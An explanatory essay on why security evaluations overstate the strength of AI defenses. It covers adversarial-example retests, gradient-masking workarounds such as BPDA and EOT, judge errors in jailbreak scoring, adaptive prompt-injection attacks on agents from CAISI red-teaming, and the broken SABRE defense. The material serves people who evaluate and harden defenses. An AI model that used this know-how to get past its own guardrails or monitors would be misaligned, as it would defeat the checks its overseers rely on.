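# Why safety evaluations make AI defenses look stronger than they are

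## What a failed attack does and does not show

In machine learning, a defense is any change developers make to a model, or to the system around it, to stop an attacker from causing a stated bad outcome. The outcome might be a misread road sign, a chatbot's instructions for making a weapon, or an email assistant forwarding its owner's files to a stranger. Some defenses retrain an image classifier so that small changes to a picture no longer fool it. Unlearning edits a trained model to remove specific knowledge or an ability. Guardrails are prompts, training methods or filters that developers add to a language model to block jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input a user writes to get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injections are instructions hidden in data the model reads, which divert it from its user's task.

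Researchers usually test a defense by attacking it and counting how often the attack works. A low count may mean that the defense is strong, that the attack was weak, or that the attack's code was broken, and researchers can't tell which from the count alone.

A count of failed attacks means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, can change and wants. For an image classifier, the threat model might be that the attacker knows everything about the network, may shift each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, and wants any wrong label. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defense, because without one a security claim is often either impossible to falsify or trivially easy to falsify. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model's internals, while in a black-box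 attack, the attacker sees only its outputs. If a company publishes the model itself, outsiders can also mount a fine-tuning attack, which means training the model further to remove a safeguard or restore unlearned knowledge. An attack that goes beyond the stated threat model may still be informative, but it does not break the defense.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts or test cases in which the attacker gets the bad outcome, as counted by some scoring method. Papers on image classifiers often report robust accuracy instead, the share of inputs the classifier still labels correctly under attack. The attack success rate depends heavily on whether one counts attempts or test cases. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison in which one jailbreak method got 392 tries at each request and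 its rival got one. If each try has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 tries will succeed about 98% of the time, so the first method could have won without being any better.

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a successful attack. For an image classifier, they only need to compare two labels, but for a language model, a judge (a person, a rule or another model) has to assess the answer. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) complain in *Position* that many judges count any answer other than a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless.

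### How an attack searches

An image classifier takes in pixel values, puts them through a long chain of arithmetic and produces a score for each label. To train it, developers use a number called the loss, which is high when the scores are wrong and low when they are right. They compute the gradient of the loss, meaning how fast it changes as each of the network's internal weights changes, and adjust the weights to bring the loss down. An attacker runs this backwards. He leaves the weights alone, computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and changes the picture so that the loss goes up:

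x_new = Π[ x + α∇ℓ(x) ]

Here x is the current image, ℓ is the loss on the correct label, ∇ℓ is its gradient and α is the step size. Π moves any pixel that differs too much from the original back into the allowed range. The attacker then repeats the step. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used between 100 and 10,000 steps, as many as it took for the search to converge. A successful search produces an adversarial example, an image that looks the same to a person but gets the wrong label.

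Gradient-based attacks rely on the gradient pointing somewhere useful. Under gradient masking, the gradient is missing or misleading, so the search stalls and the defense gets a good score even though successful attacks still exist. (Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" when the masking follows from the defense's own design.) One way around this is to estimate the slope by making small random changes to the image and comparing the network's outputs, as Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) did in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*.

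Effective attacks are harder to search for in text than in images, because a pixel can be made 1% brighter but no word is 1% of the way from "cat" to "dog". According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), one well-known gradient method takes 500 steps, with 512 queries to the model at each, to tune a suffix of only 20 tokens (words or word fragments). Rando and colleagues call such methods close to random search, and say that attacks written by hand are still better than automated ones at finding the worst inputs. So a failed automated attack is weaker evidence that a language model's defense works than it would be for an image classifier's.

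### A reported rate is a floor

Let V be a defense's true vulnerability: the success rate of the best attack the threat model allows. Nobody can try every allowed attack, so an evaluation reports R, the best rate among the attacks somebody did try. Those attacks are a subset of the allowed ones, and the maximum over a subset cannot exceed the maximum over the whole set. So

R ≤ V.

With correct scoring, a reported attack success rate can equal or understate the vulnerability but cannot overstate it. Uesato and colleagues make the same point about image classifiers in terms of loss. They say the measured risk is "biased downwards" from the true risk, and they call the gap the model's obscurity to that particular attack.

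Besides correct scoring, the inequality requires that the attacks stay within the threat model and target the real defense rather than a faulty copy of it. V and R must also refer to the same test cases, because a small sample can be unrepresentative by chance.

The "best attack" can be a series of attempts at different settings. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran one jailbreak method at 36 settings against the language model Mistral-7B. The best single setting succeeded on 81% of 100 test prompts, but for every prompt at least one setting succeeded. If the threat model lets an attacker try all 36 settings in turn, the whole series counts as one allowed attack, and V is 100%.

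A claim about V is a worst-case claim, whereas most claims in machine learning are about averages. To estimate a classifier's ordinary accuracy, one takes the mean over a sample of test images. The estimate may be too high or too low, and more images improve it. An estimate of V errs in one direction only, and if the attack is poor, adding images only gives a more precise measurement of that poor attack. Random testing is also unlikely to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure.

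Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs to find only one way past a defense, while a defender must show that no attack can succeed. Even a thousand failed attacks don't show that the next one will fail. A mathematical proof could show this in principle, but Carlini and colleagues note that existing proofs generally cover only a specific set of inputs and small changes to them.

One successful attack shows that a defense can be broken, but the defense may still be hard to break. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a public contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts at prompt injection against 13 leading models. The contestants broke every model at least once, but the models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded, which would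 matter to a buyer.

Average-case claims about defenses are also legitimate if people label them honestly. "This filter stops 95% of the jailbreaks posted online last year" is a claim about a static attack set, a fixed list of attacks that testers collected earlier and reuse. The claim may be true, and the filter may be useful against people who copy and paste old attacks. But attackers respond to defenses. Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, compares this to a cipher that shifts every letter by 13 places. Someone breaks it by shifting the letters back, so the designer changes the shift to 14. The old attack now fails every time, but the new cipher is no more secure.

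This is why researchers call for adaptive attacks, which are designed for a specific defense by someone who knows how it works. Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than existing ones. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), the strongest existing prompt injection in a public test suite succeeded 11% of the time against an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Testers then developed new attacks for that model, which succeeded 81% of the time on tasks not used during development. Anyone who stopped at the public suite would have reported 11%, even though the strongest possible attack on the same model would have succeeded at least 81% of the time.

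### Bugs, luck and bad judges

Most bugs in an attack lower R. An attack searches for unusual inputs, and nearly any mistake makes the search worse. A wrong sign moves the image in the wrong direction, and too small a step barely moves it. A mistake could in theory improve the search, but the result would still be an allowed attack, and its successes would be real. The exceptions are bugs that let the attack exceed its limits or that switch off the defense, which can produce false successes.

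Successes are also easier to check than failures, because the tester can run the successful input on the model again. A failed attack leaves no such input to test, and Carlini and colleagues warn that attacks very often fail only because someone made a correctable error in applying them.

Bad luck has the same effect as a bug. Suppose an attack depends heavily on its random starting point. In 30% of runs it succeeds on 90% of test cases, and in the other 70% of runs it succeeds on only 5%. If the attacker may rerun it until a good run comes up, V is at least 90%. A tester who runs it once will report, on average,

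0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 5% = 30.5%.

No single run gives that figure, of course. Most testers will see 5% and conclude that the defense is excellent. Now suppose the tester makes five runs and reports the best. All five are bad with probability 0.7⁵, about 17%, so the average report is

0.83 × 90% + 0.17 × 5% ≈ 76%.

That is much closer but still too low. Twenty runs would bring the average to 89.9%. In practice, CAISI saw a milder effect on five prompt-injection tasks, where the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

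The argument so far assumes perfect scoring. If a judge instead counts 20% of refusals as successes, an attack that never works will have a reported success rate, R, of 20%. If the defense is unbreakable, V is zero, so the inequality fails.

Chouldechova and colleagues give the general formula. If s is the true success rate, t the share of real successes the judge recognizes and f the share of failures it mistakes for successes, the reported rate is on average

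t × s + f × (1 − s).

The table applies this to the example, first for the judge just described and then for one that also misses 30% of the real successes.

| | True rate | Judge counts 20% of refusals as successes | Judge also misses 30% of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless attack | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Bad run | 5% | 24% | 22.5% |
| Single run, on average | 30.5% | 44% | 35% |
| Best of five runs, on average | 76% | 81% | 58% |
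| Good run | 90% | 92% | 65% |

The second judge's mistakes cancel out when the true attack success rate is 40%. It overestimates lower rates and underestimates higher ones. A tester who knows only that the judge is "fairly accurate" cannot tell whether the measured rate is too high or too low.

Repetition, which cures bad luck, makes this problem worse. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, work out the case of a judge that wrongly sees a success in just 1% of failures. If each request gets 50 tries and one apparent success is enough, that judge will mark about 39.5% of requests as broken when none of them was. (This assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent of each other.)

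Actual judges disagree by far more than 1%. Nguyen and colleagues tested a family of attacks that translates requests into less common languages. They measured a success rate of 96.0% when they checked for refusal phrases and 2.7% when they asked a language model to grade the answers. For another attack, the success rate was 0% according to a trained classifier and 37.3% according to the same language model. Disagreement alone does not establish which judge was wrong, but it shows that the choice of judge can greatly raise or lower a result.

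An evaluation error in the defense's favor makes the defense look stronger than it is. The inequality gives a reason to expect more of these errors than of the opposite kind, at least where scoring is easy. A rival explanation is that people stop looking for mistakes once they like the result. Someone who has spent months on a defense will be inclined to believe a failed attack, and someone with a new attack to publish will be inclined to believe a high success rate.

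The two explanations imply different patterns of error. If errors come from the mechanics of searching for attacks, they should favor the defense no matter who runs the test. If they come from the tester's hopes, papers that propose defenses should understate attack success and papers that propose attacks should overstate it. Errors may also favor neither side, in which case careful retests should lower the reported attack success rate about as often as they raise it.

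## Image-classifier defenses, 2018 to 2020

Image classifiers are useful for studying evaluation errors that come from the search for attacks, because the count of successful attacks doesn't depend on a judge. In 2017, 2018 and 2020, researchers retested batches of published defenses by attacking them again. Nicholas Carlini worked on all three retests, so they are not independent.

### How much an attacker may change

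Any classifier will fail if the attacker may swap a photo of a cat for a photo of a dog. A threat model therefore has to limit the perturbation, which is the difference between the original image and the altered one. Most papers limit the largest change to any single value. If δ is the perturbation and ε the limit, then

max |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

An ℓ∞ bound limits the change to each color value to at most ε. A typical ε is 0.031 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), or 8 steps out of 256. Most of the papers below use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small color photos in ten classes. Each photo has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, so the attacker can change 3,072 numbers, each by up to about 3% of the scale. An ℓ2 bound limits the square root of the summed squares of the changes, which lets the attacker change a few pixels a lot. An ℓ0 bound limits only how many pixels change.

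These bounds are a rough substitute for "looks the same to a person". One ℓ0 defense had a reported accuracy of over 75% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, against an attacker who could change 55 pixels. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) points out that changing 25 pixels is enough to make people read a digit differently, so the claim was implausible before anyone ran an attack. The paper's attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as against an undefended network.

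In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) retested detectors, which try to flag adversarial images instead of labeling them correctly. They got past all ten methods in the first seven papers that proposed such detectors. One method retrains the classifier with an extra class for adversarial images. On MNIST, it caught 98.5% of the attack images that Carlini and Wagner made for the original network without accounting for the detector. When they aimed the same attack at the retrained network, it succeeded every time with only about 10% more distortion.

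### Three ways to lose the gradient

By 2018 most designers tested their defenses against attacks that follow the gradient for many steps, and some new defenses seemed to stop these attacks. Athalye and colleagues found that many of these defenses stopped the attacks only by making the gradient unusable.

A neural network is a chain of layers. To compute the gradient, the forward pass runs the image through the layers, and the backward pass then multiplies the slopes of all the layers, from last to first. A single layer with a useless slope makes the whole gradient useless.

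**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong because some step of the defense has no useful slope. Rounding is the simplest case. Suppose a defense rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth, hoping to wipe out small changes. Call the rounding step g, and let f be the loss that the classifier computes from the rounded pixel. By the chain rule, the slope of the whole is

f′(g(x)) × g′(x).

A small change in x usually leaves its rounded value the same, so g′(x) is zero almost everywhere, and so is its product with f′. Suppose a pixel is at 0.53, which rounds to 0.5, f′ is 4, and the classifier gets the label wrong once the rounded value reaches 0.6. The attacker's next step gives 0.53 + α × 4 × 0 = 0.53, so the pixel stays the same however many steps he takes. But ε = 0.031 allows him to raise it to 0.561, which rounds to 0.6, so a successful attack exists that he can't find by following the gradient.

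The remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. The attacker keeps the real defense on the forward pass but puts a smooth stand-in for the troublesome step on the backward pass. Rounding leaves a pixel roughly where it was, so g(x) ≈ x, and the slope of x is 1. That gives

∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(u), evaluated at u = g(x).

In the example, the slope is now 4 × 1, so the attacker knows to make the pixel brighter. Attacks under an ℓ∞ bound usually use only the sign of the gradient and take steps of fixed size. With steps of 0.015, the pixel goes from 0.53 to 0.545 to 0.56, which rounds to 0.6, so the attack takes two steps.

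Real cases take longer because the stand-in is slightly wrong at each step. The stand-in also has to be used only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it in both passes, the attack became many times weaker or stopped working, presumably because the attacker was then searching for weaknesses in a different network.

Thermometer encoding, one of the defenses they broke this way, works much like the rounding example. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Each digit jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold, so it has no usable slope. The designers knew this and wrote their own attack for the encoded images. That attack left 50% of CIFAR-10 images correctly labeled at ε = 0.031. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump with a ramp on the backward pass and reduced the figure to 0%.

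**Stochastic gradients** come from defenses that use randomness at test time. One such defense resizes each image to a random size and then places it at a random position inside a larger black frame. A gradient computed for one size and position shows how to fool the network at that size and position, which may be no help at the next. The remedy, Expectation over Transformation (EOT), is to attack the average. If t is a random transformation and E means the average over all of them, then

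∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) × [∇f(t₁(x)) + … + ∇f(tₖ(x))].

The attacker draws many random transformations and averages the gradients computed under each. Suppose the gradient for one pixel is +11 on half the draws and −9 on the other half. The true average is +1, but a single draw has the wrong sign half the time. The mean of 400 draws has the right sign about 98% of the time.

The resizing defense was first tested against an attack on a small fixed set of patterns, which left the network with 32.8% accuracy. Its designers called an attack on a larger range of patterns "computationally impossible". There are about 12,500 combinations of size and position, but the attacker needs only a sample of them at each step. Athalye and colleagues sampled them using EOT and reduced the accuracy to 0.0%.

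**Vanishing and exploding gradients** arise when a defense runs a long loop before it classifies anything. The gradient is then a product of very many slopes. A hundred slopes of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003, and a hundred slopes of 1.1 to about 14,000, so the result is useless either way. Athalye and colleagues get around the loop with a change of variables. If g is the loop, they look for a function h whose outputs the loop leaves alone, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. Then

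f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z)),

and the attacker can search over z without ever differentiating the loop.

Athalye and colleagues attacked Defense-GAN, which uses a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers z into a picture of a digit. The defense searches for the z whose picture is closest to the input image, then classifies that picture instead. Athalye and colleagues searched the generator's own pictures for ones that looked like the original digit but got the wrong label, and found them every time. A perfect version of the defense would leave such a picture unchanged, but the real version's imperfect search altered it slightly, which was enough to undo the attack. They then used BPDA instead, which succeeded 45% of the time.

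### The 2018 results

Athalye and colleagues tested the nine defenses at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box security without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other, Defense-GAN, partly, each within the threat model its designers had chosen.

| Defense | Images | What its designers reported | Accuracy after the retest |
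|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% accuracy | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | Their own adaptive attack never succeeded | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | Over 60% accuracy | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | Tests with single-step attacks only | 0% (0.1% after a correction) |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% accuracy | 0% |
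| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% accuracy | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | Their attack fooled the strongest version under 5% of the time | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | A claim that the retest could not refute | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 16% accuracy | 15% |

The rows are not directly comparable because the datasets and perturbation bounds differ. ImageNet is much harder to classify than CIFAR-10, and MNIST is much easier. Most rows use an ℓ∞ bound with ε = 0.031 and the last uses 0.015, but input transformations and Defense-GAN use an ℓ2 bound. The last two defenses train the network on adversarial examples, and their designers had already attacked them properly.

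The second row is odd because a simple attack beat a more sophisticated one. Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how an image sits among its nearest neighbors inside the network. Its designers proposed it for studying adversarial images, not as a defense. They tried an attack that followed the measure's gradient to lower it, but an image's nearest neighbors change as the attack alters the image, so the gradient points toward neighbors that are soon no longer the nearest. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and made images that the classifier mislabeled with high confidence. The detector classified 97% of these images as normal, compared with 98% of ordinary images.

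Some designers, including PixelDefend's, had considered a stronger attack but set it aside because it took too much computing time. PixelDefend's designers also cited vanishing gradients. Athalye and colleagues don't accept such limits on an attacker's computation in a threat model. They write that if two defenses are equally easy to fool, but attacking the first takes one second and attacking the second takes ten, the second is no more robust than the first.

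A weak attack can also do harm during training. Designers often combine their defense with adversarial training, which can only teach a network to resist the kinds of attack it is trained on. Thermometer encoding was combined with adversarial training against its designers' own weak attack. It seemed to reach 80% accuracy but fell to 30% under BPDA, well below what adversarial training achieves alone.

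### A mistake in the attacker's favor

The correction in the table concerns stochastic activation pruning. This defense randomly switches off some of a network's neurons each time the network runs, and is more likely to keep those with the largest values. *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (2018) notes that the defended network approaches the undefended one as the defense draws more neurons to keep.

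Athalye and colleagues wrote their own version of the defense but left out a step in which the original averages its output over many random runs. To reach the reported accuracy on ordinary images, they then had to draw twice as many neurons per layer, which made their copy closer to an undefended network. Guneet Dhillon, who had helped design the defense, and Carlini, who had written the faulty copy, identified the error in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020). The 2018 attack mostly failed when they ran it on a correct version, even with more than 10,000 steps.

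Dhillon and Carlini noticed that images made to fool the undefended network also fooled the network defended by pruning 70% of the time, more often than the direct attack did. So they kept the pruning on the forward pass, took gradients from the undefended network on the backward pass, and reduced the defended network's accuracy to 0.1%.

The 2018 conclusion about this defense was therefore correct, but the evidence for it was flawed, and the published record overstated what the attack could do for more than two years. A reported attack success rate is usually a lower bound, but this case is an exception because the attack was run on a faulty copy of the defense. The error favored the team that made it, which is consistent with the idea that people miss mistakes when they like the result. Dhillon and Carlini say that nobody would have found the error if both teams had not published their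 code.

### Thirteen more defenses

According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defenses whose designers had followed the standard advice and tried an adaptive attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (Carlini, 2020), a blog post on the project, counts ten such defenses among the thirteen the team studied. Carlini had expected to find that defenses had "undeniably" improved, but the team got around all thirteen using existing techniques.

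The table shows the six defenses for which Tramèr and colleagues give before-and-after accuracies on CIFAR-10. For the others, they mostly measured detection rates or the distortion required for a successful attack. The perturbation bound is ε = 8/255, except for ensemble diversity, where it is 0.01.

| Defense | Reported accuracy | After the retest | Weakness in the original test |
|---|---|---|---|
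| k-Winners Take All, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | Followed gradients that were valid only over tiny distances |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% | Numerically unstable gradients |
| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% | Too few steps, and too small |
| Mixup inference | About 57% | 43.9% | Averaged finished attacks instead of gradients |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% | Did not average gradients over the randomness |
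| Asymmetrical adversarial training, first version | 30% | 11% | Loss did not track success |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, second version | 55% | 37% | Loss did not track success |

Ensemble diversity shows how much a result can depend on attack settings. The defense trains several networks to disagree with each other and averages their answers. Its designers tested it with standard attacks of ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues broke it without needing any insight into how it worked. They started from the designers' code and made the steps three times larger, which cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Increasing the number of steps to 50 cut it to 20%, and 250 steps cut it to 10%. More steps made no difference, so they concluded that this search had converged. Repeating the attack three times from random starting points gave 7%. They then switched to an attack that starts from a badly distorted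 image and moves back toward the original, which gave 5%. Repeating that attack on the remaining images gave 0%.

Mixup inference blends each image with randomly chosen others before classifying it. Its designers tested it by running several complete attacks and then averaging the resulting perturbations. Each attack followed a noisy gradient and mostly failed, and averaging failed perturbations usually produces another that fails. Averaging the gradients at every step instead, similar to EOT, reduced accuracy to 43.9%. The same network without the blending scores 42.5%, so the defense added almost no protection.

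Carlini complains in his post that these defenses failed in largely the same way as earlier ones, often because they obfuscated gradients, making them hard for an attack to follow. He is most worried that designers now argued at length that their defenses did not do this. But obfuscated gradients don't explain all thirteen failures. In some cases the gradient was usable, but the attacker was optimizing the wrong objective.

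### When a higher loss is not a better attack

A gradient attack raises a loss, and the tester decides what that loss measures. For a plain classifier the choice is easy, because the loss on the correct label tracks the attacker's goal. Once a defense adds detectors, votes or thresholds, the attacker has several goals, and the tester has to combine them into one loss. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. If the loss is inconsistent, the image with the highest loss may be one that the defense handles correctly, so even a perfect search can fail, and more steps or better gradients won't help.

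Asymmetrical adversarial training is the clearest example. The defense has one detector for each of the ten classes, and designers train each detector to give a high score to images of its own class and a low score to perturbed images of any other. In one version, the label is the class with the highest score, and the defense rejects the image if even that score is too low. The designers attacked this version by maximizing

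L = the highest score among the wrong classes.

That looks sensible, since a wrong class has to come out on top. But the loss leaves out the score of the right class. Suppose an image of a cat starts with a cat score of 5 and a best wrong score of 3, and the attacker can reach either of these two images:

| | Cat score | Best wrong score | Loss | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 3 | 3 | Cat |
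| Image A | 9 | 7 | 7 | Cat |
| Image B | 3 | 4 | 4 | Wrong |

A perfect search will choose image A and report that the attack failed. The numbers are invented, but Tramèr and colleagues describe this problem, in which all the scores rise together. Their own loss is the score of one chosen wrong class minus the highest score of any other class. Once this difference is positive, the attack keeps raising the chosen class's score so that the defense doesn't reject the image. They ran the attack for each of the nine wrong classes and kept the best result. The defense's accuracy fell from 55% to 37%.

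In the other version, a normal classifier picks the label, and the detector for that label then accepts or rejects the image. The designers' attack first fooled the classifier, then raised the score of whichever wrong-class detector was highest. But if the classifier labels the image "dog", only the dog detector matters. Raising the truck detector's score uses up part of the attacker's limited perturbation without helping, so fewer attacks succeed. When Tramèr and colleagues aimed both stages of the attack at the same class, accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

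They had chosen this defense because its designers "seemed to have done everything right", and initially expected it to hold. The designers had built it from ordinary networks, tested the detectors separately and written an adaptive attack on the whole defense. One badly chosen term in that attack made the defense look much stronger than it was. The remaining robustness may well be real, since doubling the number of steps and using ten random restarts lowered it by only about one more percentage point.

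A second defense, proposed in a paper called *The Odds are Odd*, fails in a stranger way: beyond a certain point, raising the usual loss makes the attack worse. The defense adds random noise to an image and checks whether the network's scores shift in a suspicious way. Let y be the label the network gives, i some other label and z the scores. The defense rejects the image if the sum of these two terms is too high for any i:

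1. the average of z_i − z_y when the image has noise added;
2. z_y − z_i for the image without noise.

The first term is high if noise tends to flip the label, and the second is high if the network is unusually confident. Standard attacks raise one or the other. An attack that looks for the smallest possible change stops just across the border between two labels, where a little noise will flip the label back. An attack that maximizes the loss goes far past the border, where the network is more confident than it ever is about a normal image. The designers also tried EOT, which keeps the label stable under noise but doesn't reduce the excess confidence. They reported that the defense detected 71.4% of attacks.

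Tramèr and colleagues dropped the usual loss and instead searched for a perturbation that would make the network's scores match those of an ordinary image from another class. Matching all the scores made the confidence look ordinary too. This fooled the classifier every time, and the defense detected only 17% of the attacks, or 10% in a more elaborate version with ten kinds of noise. When they also averaged over the noise, the defense detected none of the attacks, though it flags some ordinary images by mistake.

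An attack can succeed even with an inconsistent loss. Another of the thirteen defenses takes a majority vote among three networks. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of the three outputs, knowing that an average and a vote can disagree, and still reduced the defense's accuracy to 1.5%. A flawed loss is therefore a reason to distrust an attack's result only when the attack fails.

All thirteen design teams were contacted about the results, and the twelve that replied confirmed them. Tramèr and colleagues were judging the original evaluations, and they say the ideas behind the defenses may still have merit. ME-Net, which hides random pixels, reconstructs the image and trains on the result, gives some support to this. When the researchers attacked the trained network without the reconstruction step, they could not get its accuracy below 10%, although it had not been trained on adversarial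 examples. Training on damaged images seems to have made it slightly robust, though less so than its designers claimed.

### What the counts can prove

In their 2018 retest, Athalye and colleagues included every accepted paper at one conference that met their conditions, except two with proofs and one that claimed only black-box security, so they can't be accused of picking easy targets. But the sample was small, with seven failures among nine defenses. If those nine were a random sample of all such defenses, that result would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 40% to 97%.

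Selection in the 2020 retest was looser. Tramèr and colleagues required that a defense had appeared at one of three leading conferences and illustrated a distinct idea. When two defenses rested on the same idea, they chose one. Carlini wrote in his post that the thirteen "looked interesting". Some interested the team because they seemed strong, and k-Winners Take All interested them because its designers deliberately broke the gradient, which prior work had called a fundamental flaw. The sample was not random, so thirteen failures out of thirteen don't imply a failure rate of at least about 79%, as they would in a random sample. Tramèr and colleagues say they reported every defense they initially selected, so they didn't hide any that held up. Their result shows that peer reviewers accepted thirteen overstated claims, and that in the ten cases where the designers had tried an adaptive attack,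 the attack was too weak to reveal the problem.

Both studies also drew on published papers. Carlini says that each of the three conferences was receiving between fifty and a hundred defense papers, and that reviewers tended to reject those without very strong results. If two defenses are equally good, a paper whose testing mistake makes its defense look better is much more likely to be accepted than one whose mistake makes its defense look worse. So even if mistakes went both ways equally often, most of those in published papers would favor the defense. The two retests are therefore good evidence about published defenses, but weaker evidence that testing in general makes defenses look stronger.

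*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) covers a broader sample but has its own problems. The researchers searched 612,495 papers for defenses with public code and found 211 that clearly qualified and differed from each other. Most of the code would not run after a few hours' work, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. They tested whether AI agents could break these without help. The best agent broke 21%, and in a later version of the paper a group of agents together broke 37%. These rates measure the agents of the time more than the defenses, and the researchers warn that a break is not conclusive, because they may have simplified the defense or chosen poor settings. They also note that later analysis had by then shown over thirty peer-reviewed defenses to be ineffective, but they don't say how many retests failed to break a defense, so that figure gives no failure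 rate either.

### Purification comes back

Like PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, the later defense DiffPure cleans an image before classifying it. It uses a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step. DiffPure adds noise to the incoming image and has the model remove it, in the hope that the attacker's changes will disappear along with the noise. Computing an exact gradient requires the intermediate results of each of the many cleaning steps, which normally take more memory to store than testers have. The DiffPure paper used an approximate gradient instead and reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

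An attacker can compute exact gradients by storing only the intermediate images and redoing the rest of the computation during the backward pass, which saves memory but takes more time. Du, Hill and Cai (2026) used this method in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* to bring the accuracy down to between 43% and 46%. Others had used it earlier, but Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) report in *DiffBreak* that they found faults in every implementation before theirs. These faults made the defense look stronger than it was. One came from rounding. A widely used software library stored the time steps in a slightly different format, so the backward pass could run the model at slightly different time steps than the forward pass had.

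Du and colleagues also found a mistake that makes defenses look weaker than they are. Cleaning is random, so the same image may fool the classifier on one run and not on the next. Some testers stopped at the first run in which the classifier failed and counted the image as a success for the attacker. The classifier's published accuracy under one earlier attack was 46.88%, but when Du and colleagues checked it with fresh runs, the classifier got 55% right on a single run and 62% when they averaged 50 runs.

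The threat model determines whether stopping at the first failure is a mistake. Suppose an altered image fools the classifier on 20% of runs. The classifier's average over many runs will be correct, so Du and colleagues would count the defense as having held. But an attacker who can submit the image ten times has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, chance of getting through at least once. Kassis and colleagues argue that in settings such as spam filtering, nothing stops an attacker from trying again. When they use corrected gradients and count any failure among repeated runs as a success for the attacker, the accuracy of this kind of defense drops below 17.19%.

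## SABRE: a published defense undone by single lines of code

The coding mistakes in SABRE, another defense that cleans images before classifying them, are unusually well documented. Diallo and Patras (2024) presented it in *Sabre* at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference. SABRE filters an image by how coarse or fine its patterns are, reconstructs it, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Diallo and Patras claimed that it cut the attack success rate on a standard set of images from 29% to 11%.

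Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, reduced SABRE's robust accuracy to 0% by changing one line of the designers' code. The designers responded with a modified defense, which he broke by changing another line, and the exchange continued through four versions of the code. Carlini published his analysis on May 6, 2024, and revised it on May 27 and July 1. Most of the following account of the designers' replies comes from him.

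### Numbers that could not be right

Readers could have known that something was wrong without opening the code, because one of the paper's results is mathematically impossible.

It concerns MNIST, the set of handwritten digits. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an attacker with ε = 0.5 can set every pixel to 0.5. Black pixels go up by 0.5, white pixels come down by 0.5, and the rest move less. Every digit turns into the same gray square, so the classifier has no way to tell which digit it used to be. If it always gives the gray square the same label, it will be right for one digit in ten. Randomness doesn't help. If the classifier answers "0" with probability p₀, "1" with probability p₁ and so on, its accuracy over ten equally common digits is

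(p₀ + p₁ + … + p₉) / 10 = 1/10.

The real test set has slightly more 1s than other digits, so a classifier that always answers "1" scores about 11%. According to Carlini's paper, SABRE's reported accuracy at ε = 0.5 was about 93%. Carlini's 2024 blog post for general readers, *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, gives only "over 60%", which is also impossible.

An attacker can turn every digit into the gray square only when ε is at least 0.5. At ε = 0.3, a black pixel can rise only to 0.3 and a white one can fall only to 0.7, so the digit stays visible and a perfect classifier could still read it. The impossible accuracy figure therefore doesn't refute SABRE's results for smaller perturbations. But the designers' attack failed to find the gray square, even though finding it takes no computation. That is a good reason to doubt the other cases where the attack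 found nothing.

The paper also reports higher accuracy on attacked images (up to 95.68%) than on unaltered ones (83.57%). An attacker can always leave the image alone, so the best attack can't do worse than no attack. Yet the classifier got 16.43% of unaltered images wrong, almost four times the lowest error rate reported under attack, 4.32%.

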